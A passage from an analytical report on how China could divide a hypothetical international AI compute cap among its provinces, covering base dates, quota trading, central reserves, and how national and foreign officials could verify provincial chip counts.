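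How much computing capacity a province could add before the count would depend on how much warning it had. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. But the site's capacity doubled between May and August 2026 because another building was almost ready. A province with half-finished centers and good connections to a chipmaker could gain a lot from three months' notice, while one with an empty field could gain nothing. Provinces might also pay owners to bring in old servers just before the count.

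An early base date would remove most of this incentive. If the central government used the figures for the end of 2025, no province could change them now. But that date would exclude about 860 EFLOPS that came into service over the next seven months, some of it with real customers. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger would get credit for less than a quarter of the computing power it had in August.

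Provinces would disagree about the date. Guizhou would do better with the earlier one. Its target for 2026 is 190 EFLOPS of total computing power, and even if all of that were for AI, it would be less than 8 percent of the national total for July, below Guizhou's share at the end of 2025. Hohhot would probably want to wait, since it hopes to more than triple its 2025 capacity by the end of 2026. The city of Beijing plans to add more than 70 EFLOPS during the year, according to 钛媒体's *北京经信局张宇航：建设万卡算力集群，年内实现新增智能算力规模7万P以上*. Guangdong has reason to prefer an even later date, because under its computing plan the Shaoguan cluster would reach 250 EFLOPS in 2027.

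The central government could keep the date secret by counting the chips first and announcing afterward that the count determined the quotas. Provinces then couldn't rush to build before a known deadline. But once they suspected that a count was coming, they would have a reason to build as early as possible and keep building. Officials who knew the date could also warn a favored province. Secrecy would work best if the count took place before anyone expected a treaty, which would make a secret date much like an early one.

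Averaging capacity over several years, as the environment ministry did with refrigerant producers' output, would weaken the incentive to add capacity just before the count, and it would not require secrecy. With a three-year average, 100 EFLOPS installed at the start of the final year would count as only 33. Owners could get around a rule that excluded idle chips by running pointless calculations until the count was over.

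It is harder to decide whether chips that reached China in breach of American export controls should earn quota. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If these chips earned quota, their owners would have a good reason to declare them, but the United States might object to rewarding smugglers' customers. If the chips earned no quota, their owners might keep a large amount of computing power hidden.

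### Charging the host or the user

When a company in Beijing uses chips in Inner Mongolia, officials have to decide which of the two quotas the computing counts against. Counting it against Inner Mongolia's would be simpler to enforce, but many outside companies would then have to compete with local firms for the region's quota. By Xinhua's count, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies already have operations there.

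Counting compute against the quota of the user's home province would avoid that competition, but companies could try to change which province counts as home. DeepSeek, for example, might set up a subsidiary in Hohhot and ask to count as a local user. Compute at Horinger involves three places, because the chips are in Inner Mongolia, their owner, Huawei, has its head office in Shenzhen, and the customers may be in Beijing or anywhere else.

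The charging method also has to match the way the central government divides the cap. Grandfathering by location works fairly well with charging the host, since Inner Mongolia would get 266 EFLOPS for the machines it already has. If the central government charged users instead, the region would need only about 106 of those 266 to cover users outside the capital. The capital would need 160 EFLOPS for its existing use of Inner Mongolia's chips, but it would receive less than 92 for its own chips. A demand rule, by contrast, gives the quota to the user's province, so charging the host would leave Inner Mongolia short.

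Chinese regions already argue about similar questions without a compute cap. In July 2026, the Economic Observer described disputes over which region should get the tax from shared computing projects, count their output in its statistics, and supply their energy-use quota. These disputes are probably easier to settle than one over compute quotas, because regions can divide tax revenue after a center opens, while under a cap the center couldn't legally operate until someone had provided the compute quota.

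The cluster that Chongqing wants at its shared base in Xinjiang would raise the same question. Chongqing's plan sets the city's 2027 target in "dispatchable" AI computing capacity and doesn't specify whether chips in Xinjiang count. It does little harm today if both governments report them. Under a cap, if the cluster had 10,000 Ascend 910C chips, charging both governments would use 16 EFLOPS of quota for 8 EFLOPS of computing, and charging neither would leave the cluster outside the cap.

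Beijing also depends on its neighbors. Its digital economy plan of September 2026 calls for some computing power inside the city and more from outside, under unified dispatch. That month, Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei signed a cooperation agreement on computing. They could pool their quotas. If the national cap were divided by population, the pool would be about 155 EFLOPS, enough for one 100,000-chip cluster and about the same amount of computing power for all other users. The three would still have to agree on who got the cluster, and their chips would far exceed the pooled quota.

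### Trading quotas between provinces

Trading could correct some of the mismatch between quotas and chips. Under the population rule, Inner Mongolia would have 326 EFLOPS of computing power but a quota for only 34, while Henan would probably have quota to spare. If owners in Inner Mongolia rented the missing 292 EFLOPS of quota at a hypothetical price of $10 million per EFLOPS a year, they would pay other provinces $2.9 billion a year. Chips bought at Horinger's cost and written off over five years lose about $16 million in value per EFLOPS each year, so many owners might pay the $10 million to avoid leaving them idle.

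In a well-functioning quota market, the formula would mostly determine who got paid, and the chips could stay where power was cheap. A province that wanted to host a large cluster could rent quota from several others.

But a governor may refuse to sell quota, either to keep room for future projects or to avoid helping a rival. Provinces that share rivers have rarely traded water quotas, even though the rules allow it. The central government could require provinces to offer for sale any quota they hadn't used for three months, but provinces might then run useless computations to keep their quota.

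The central government could also auction the whole cap to companies and divide the money among provinces by population. Poor provinces would get income without having to attract data centers they didn't need. Companies would hold the quotas, and the provinces would have only a claim on the revenue. The central government might need to limit how much one company could buy, or the richest firms could outbid everyone else.

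### Keeping a central reserve

A central reserve would solve the minimum-size problem more directly. If the central government kept 30 percent of the invented cap, or 600 EFLOPS, it would have enough for seven clusters of 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. The provinces would divide the other 1,400 EFLOPS. Inner Mongolia's population-based quota would fall from 34 EFLOPS to 24, but a cluster in the region that used the reserve wouldn't count against that quota.

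Officials could lend quota for one training run and take it back afterward. If runs lasted three months, seven clusters could serve 28 projects a year. This would suit shared clusters better than private ones, because a company that had spent billions of dollars on chips wouldn't want to switch them off for the other nine months. The company would also have a reason to describe everyday work as part of a training run.

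China's need for a reserve would depend on the rest of the treaty. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, Horinger's chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit for one training run in about nine hours. Under such a limit, nobody could lawfully use a cluster of that size for a training run lasting months, so the central government could divide the reserve among the provinces.

### Provincial quotas for small users

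Provinces could also allocate quotas only to small users. A ministry would give quotas directly to companies and institutions with more than, say, 1 EFLOPS, and provinces would divide a separate pool among the rest. If the pool were a tenth of the cap, or 200 EFLOPS, and were split among provinces by population, Guangdong would get about 18 EFLOPS and Inner Mongolia about 3.4.

Small amounts of compute can serve such users. China Information News describes a 232 PFLOPS AI computing center in Meishan, Sichuan, and another in Taizhou, Zhejiang, with 400 PFLOPS in its first phase. Inner Mongolia's 3.4 EFLOPS would supply eight centers the size of Taizhou's first phase, and even Tibet could have one. Population also suits this pool better than it suits the whole cap, because hospitals, schools and local firms are spread out roughly as people are.

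Large developers would no longer depend on a provincial government for quota, so officials could do less damage by favoring local firms. But a company with 3 EFLOPS might split into four subsidiaries to get under the threshold and qualify for provincial quotas, and its province might help if that kept the company in the area. Officials would therefore have to count each corporate group as one user. They would also need a rule for growing companies, because a start-up with 0.9 EFLOPS might delay buying more chips if it might lose its provincial quota before the ministry approved a new one.

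### Changing the formula gradually

The central government could also combine the formulas and change their weights over time. A quota based half on existing capacity and half on population would give Inner Mongolia 150 EFLOPS. Moving from grandfathering to a population formula in equal steps over five years would cut the province's quota by about 46 EFLOPS a year.

Five years is also how long accountants usually take to write off servers. Owners could let old machines wear out in Inner Mongolia and put their replacements in provinces with more quota, so they would scrap fewer working chips, though electricity might cost more in those provinces. The plan would also have to keep the original base date, because if officials updated the capacity figures every year, provinces would have a reason to keep adding chips throughout the transition.

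## Could anyone check a compute cap that is divided by province?

If a national compute cap came into force and Beijing divided it among the provinces, Beijing would want to check whether each province kept to its quota, and the other treaty members would want to check whether China kept to the cap. The two checks could have different results. If Inner Mongolia exceeded its quota by 20 EFLOPS while Henan left 50 EFLOPS of its quota unused, Inner Mongolia would have broken Beijing's rules, but China would have complied with the treaty.

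### From paper forms to automated monitoring

No cap exists, but central agencies already collect much of the data needed to check one. Until recently they relied on companies to fill in forms. In January 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission passed on an order from MIIT to list every data center with more than 100 standard racks in an online register. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 100 racks draw 250 kilowatts, enough to run about 180 H100s. The MIRI treaty draft would cover sites with more than 16 H100s.

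The NDRC, MIIT and the NDA then ran a national census of computing power. Shanghai's census notice, dated April 17, asked companies to describe the facilities they had built, were building or planned to build as of March 31, 2025, including the number of chips and the share made in China. Companies had until April 22 to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. They were primarily responsible for the accuracy of their figures. The commission promised to trace errors and hold people to account, but the notice doesn't mention site visits.

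MIIT wants to automate more of this work. In January 2026 it issued a notice on automated monitoring, which its newspaper, China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026), describes as a step toward a single national ledger of computing resources. After pilots, the provinces and "key computing firms" were to join in two batches and send their data through MIIT's China Computing Platform. The system should cover all 31 provincial-level units and the key firms by the end of 2026. The ministry also ordered a procedure for checking data quality, but the newspaper doesn't explain how the checks work or which firms count as key.

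A November 2025 specification from Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, gives a better idea of what such a system can collect. It applies only to the city's own platform, so MIIT's requirements may differ. Under the specification, computing centers report every day. For each AI chip card, they list its ID, server, brand, model and rated speed. They also name their customers, state how much computing each one rents on Chinese and on Nvidia chips, and send 24 hourly readings of how heavily each customer's chips were used. They upload the rental contracts separately.

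The center encrypts and signs each report, so the city can tell who sent the data and that nobody changed them on the way. But the center's own software produces the readings, so an operator could sign a false report. To catch it, officials would have to compare the report with something the operator doesn't control, such as the grid company's meter, or go and count the cards.

### How much of the country reports

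CGTN reported that the national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 of 1,880 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026. That left about 510 EFLOPS outside the platform, more than Inner Mongolia's entire capacity. Officials evidently counted those chips some other way, probably with forms like the ones Shanghai sent out.

*First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provincial platforms had joined the China Computing Platform by August 2025 and that the goal was to connect all 31 by 2028. Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Gansu, which all have far more computing power than most provinces, weren't among the ten. On September 13, 2026, Xinhua announced that all 31 platforms were connected, more than a year ahead of schedule.

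The announcement doesn't give the share of capacity that the platform covers. A provincial platform can be linked to the national one even if many of the province's data centers send it no data. A week later, another Xinhua article described the national platform as "steadily connecting" the provincial ones, which sounds less complete. The platform in CGTN's report may also be a different system, since the report concerns the NDA's work and MIIT has its own platform. If so, we can infer little about MIIT's coverage from the 72 percent figure from March.

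Some suppliers report their computing power because it helps them find customers. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers to offer computing power through the city's platform if they promised to report its type and scale. An internet company that uses all its chips for its own products has no such reason to join, and such companies probably own a large part of China's AI computing power. MIIT's inclusion of key firms is therefore at least as important as the number of provinces.

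### Honest figures that still mislead

A provincial total can be badly wrong even if nobody lies, for example when it combines figures for different number formats. Shenzhen's computing plan for 2024 and 2025 (深圳市) set targets of 14 EFLOPS for general computing in a 32-bit format, 25 for AI in a 16-bit format and 2 for supercomputers in a 64-bit format. The sum of these, 41 EFLOPS, wouldn't measure anything useful.

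Xiamen's form has a similar problem. Operators enter each card's speed, but the form doesn't specify a number format, and if the rating is a range, they enter the maximum. The form's example lists two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo, at 280 trillion operations per second each. Huawei rates the first card at that speed with 16-bit numbers, but the second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the second card is half as fast. The example is only an illustration, but a center that followed it with 10,000 Atlas 300I Duo cards would report 2.8 EFLOPS when it had 1.4 by the national measure.

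LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025) describes MIIT's draft plan to write or revise more than 50 computing standards by 2027. For a cap, central officials could measure compute more simply by ignoring the speeds that operators report, counting the cards of each model, and multiplying each count by one official speed for that model.

Some local figures also include unfinished projects. CGTN's *China's 'digital valley' reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) counts 50 data centers in Guizhou as "built or under construction", and Shenzhen's figure of about 62,000 P in March 2025 also combined the two. That figure doesn't show whether Shenzhen had already passed its AI target of 25 EFLOPS, or 25,000 P. The 2025 census collected data on both finished and unfinished centers, so central officials may be able to separate them even where local announcements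 don't.

Two governments may also count the same chips, as Chongqing and Xinjiang could with their shared base. A new system of identity codes could help officials find these duplicates. According to a 2026 notice from Shanghai, a national node issues a unique code to computing resources when they join the network and its market. If both governments reported the same code, central officials could remove one entry. But the codes are meant for computing that owners offer to others, so officials would have to extend them to private clusters to enforce a cap.

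### Invented revenue and output

Deliberate falsification is harder to correct, and Chinese local governments have a record of it. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, Chen Qiufa, admitted that its cities and counties had faked their fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. State media reported that they had overstated government revenue by about 20 percent. A year later, when Inner Mongolia admitted reporting nonexistent industrial output, it also withdrew about a quarter of its reported revenue for 2016.

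Tianjin's case is the closest to counting computing power. In January 2018 its Binhai New Area lowered its reported 2016 GDP from about 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. Reports at the time attributed much of the difference to companies that had registered in the zone but did business elsewhere. A province that counted every chip owned by locally registered companies would make the same mistake.

These admissions don't show how common falsification was. New leaders also find it easier to admit their predecessors' exaggerations, and Chen Qiufa became governor only after the years in question. Better evidence comes from comparing official figures with data that local officials don't control. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used value-added tax records to estimate the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms. They concluded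 that official figures overstated China's annual growth by about 1.7 percentage points between 2008 and 2016.

The central statisticians knew that local figures were too high and had cut them by an average of about 5 percent of GDP since the mid-2000s. But Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that local exaggeration increased after 2008 and the adjustment didn't keep up. Beijing could likewise fall behind with computing figures if it relied on a standard discount.

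No one has published comparable evidence about computing power, but the same pressure exists because governments set targets for it. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set national targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and provinces, cities and districts have set their own. If today's figures are false, they are more likely to be too high than too low.

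### A cap would reward low figures

A compute cap would reverse the incentive, rewarding provinces for underreporting. A province with 300 EFLOPS could report 250 to stay within a quota of 250 and keep all its customers. When officials exaggerate a company's sales to meet a growth target, the company may object if the tax office then asks for more money. Chip owners would have less reason to object to underreporting under a cap, because they would gain from it too.

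China's experience with air pollution limits suggests that automated monitoring can become less reliable when limits get stricter. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from automatic monitors in power plant chimneys with satellite measurements of sulfur dioxide. When stricter limits took effect in July 2014, the monitors recorded a fall in sulfur dioxide of about 14 percent. In the regions with the toughest new limits, the satellite data didn't confirm the fall. Satellites measure the air above a plant imprecisely, so this doesn't prove that the plants cheated.

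Grandfathering would reward a province for overstating its capacity in the count that sets quotas, and then for understating it once it had its quota. Under the invented cap of 2,000 EFLOPS, Inner Mongolia could raise its quota from 266 EFLOPS to about 311 by overstating its capacity by 20 percent. Officials in Beijing could look for this reversal and send inspectors to any province whose reported capacity jumped before the count and then fell by more than the cap required.

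The records that Beijing collects now, before any cap, are therefore unusually valuable. Most owners have no reason yet to hide a chip, and an ID that disappeared from the register after a treaty would need an explanation. The main exception is owners of Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, who may already prefer not to list them.

Electricity use provides an independent check, but mainly on single sites. Chinese computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6 percent of the national total, according to China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 100 EFLOPS running all year would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 percent of the sector's total. An error of that size would be too small to notice in national statistics, but the same chips at one site would draw 140 megawatts, and the grid company would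 know.

### What a treaty partner could see

A foreign government would start with much less information. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. They warn that some countries deliberately underreport their computing facilities and that the dataset has gaps, especially on China. They couldn't identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects.

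Satellite images help outsiders estimate the compute at the largest sites, as Epoch AI did for the Horinger data center, but its estimate could be wrong by tens of EFLOPS. If Inner Mongolia exceeded a quota of 266 EFLOPS by a tenth, the excess would be 27 EFLOPS, far too little for outsiders to detect this way. The uncertainty about smuggled chips is even larger, with about 1,300 EFLOPS between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range.

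A partner would therefore need access to records and sites inside China, which the register and monitoring in the MIRI draft would provide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) identifies six approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. Some of the technology still needs research. The paper concentrates on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so a county center with 50 chips would need other arrangements.

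None of these methods requires provincial quotas. A partner needs to know which chips are in which building, and it can add up the national total regardless of whose quota they use. The provincial division would matter to a partner only if it changed the quality of the records or how the people who kept them behaved.

Chinese law could also prevent some checks. The NDA's survey rules of January 2025 quote an article of the Statistics Law that bans anyone from giving outsiders survey data that could identify a respondent, or using such data for anything except statistics. If Beijing collected computing data under that law, it couldn't give a company's figures to a foreign inspector or use them to fine the company. Shanghai's census notice likewise forbids companies to disclose the data to any organization. China would need to create a separate rule requiring companies to report under the treaty,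 as it has for refrigerants.

Of the data Xiamen collects, card models, numbers and locations would be enough for a partner to check a limit on total capacity. Customers' names and contracts could stay with Chinese officials. If the treaty also limited what the chips could be used for, the partner would need to know more about how they were used, and China would have more reason to refuse.

### More records and local inspectors

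Provincial quotas could give a partner more documents to compare. To divide its share, a province would have to keep a list of quota holders, and it would already have energy reviews and land records for many of their buildings. The grid company, telecom carriers and chip suppliers would have their own records. If the province listed 5,000 chips at a site where the supplier had delivered 8,000, an inspector would have a reason to visit that site.

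These comparisons are useful only if different people produce the records. If a data center tells the province how many chips it has, the province tells MIIT and MIIT tells the partner, all three registers will match even if the original number was false. Records from companies that work across many provinces may be better. Richardson and colleagues describe a proposal to have data center operators keep records and verify AI companies' promises. China Telecom, for instance, could supply one list covering its sites in every province, but a foreign government would have to trust a Chinese state company. Washington has more influence over American operators, which run 48 percent of the projects outside the United States by investment value.

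Provinces could also provide inspectors. In its plan for 2026, MIIT told local authorities to inspect the energy use of all firms in certain industries, including computing facilities, by the end of 2027 (China Electronics News 中国电子报, 2026). Like the provincial offices that help police refrigerant makers, these inspectors already have a reason to enter the buildings. They now check whether a facility wastes electricity, so they would need training to identify chips.

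The chance of catching a violation depends on how many sites inspectors visit. Suppose a register lists 3,000 sites, and 30 of them have more chips than they declared. If foreign inspectors visit 60 sites at random, they have about a 45 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 30. If local inspectors visit 300 at random, the chance rises to about 96 percent. The foreign inspectors could spend some of their 60 visits on sites that local inspectors had already approved, to check the local inspectors' work. Random visits to registered sites wouldn't find unregistered ones.

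### More hands on the figures

Local inspectors might not want to find violations. They work for governments that benefit from the data centers, and a province that reported its own violation could lose computing power or have to turn away investors. Spot checks by the central government would help, as would inspectors from another province.

Rivalry between provinces might also help, depending on the penalties. If Beijing cut every province's quota to make up for hidden chips, officials in Guangdong would have good reason to report their suspicions about Inner Mongolia. They would not have that reason if each province's quota were fixed, because hidden chips in Inner Mongolia would not reduce Guangdong's quota.

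Beijing would also know less about individual users if provinces divided the quota and reported only totals. It could avoid this by also requiring every owner to report to a central database, as refrigerant producers do. Such a database would help a partner check the cap more than the choice of provinces or firms as quota holders would, because the partner could trace a disputed total back to a building.

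Besides the risk of a province deceiving Beijing, a treaty partner would worry that Beijing itself might cheat. Provincial records would be much less reassuring in that case, because the party appoints the provincial leaders and could order them to support a false declaration. But more officials would have to know about it, and any of them might talk. The whistleblower programs that Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues discuss would therefore have some value, though reporting such a secret to a foreign government would be extremely dangerous for a Chinese official.

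Provincial quotas could also make a violation harder to interpret. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in Guizhou, Beijing could blame the provincial government, and the other parties to the treaty might be unable to tell whether that was true. Beijing could blame a company under direct allocation, but blaming a province would be more believable because a province has more power to hide things without Beijing's help. The treaty would hold China responsible either way, but the other parties might respond very differently to a disobedient governor than to a national decision to break the agreement.
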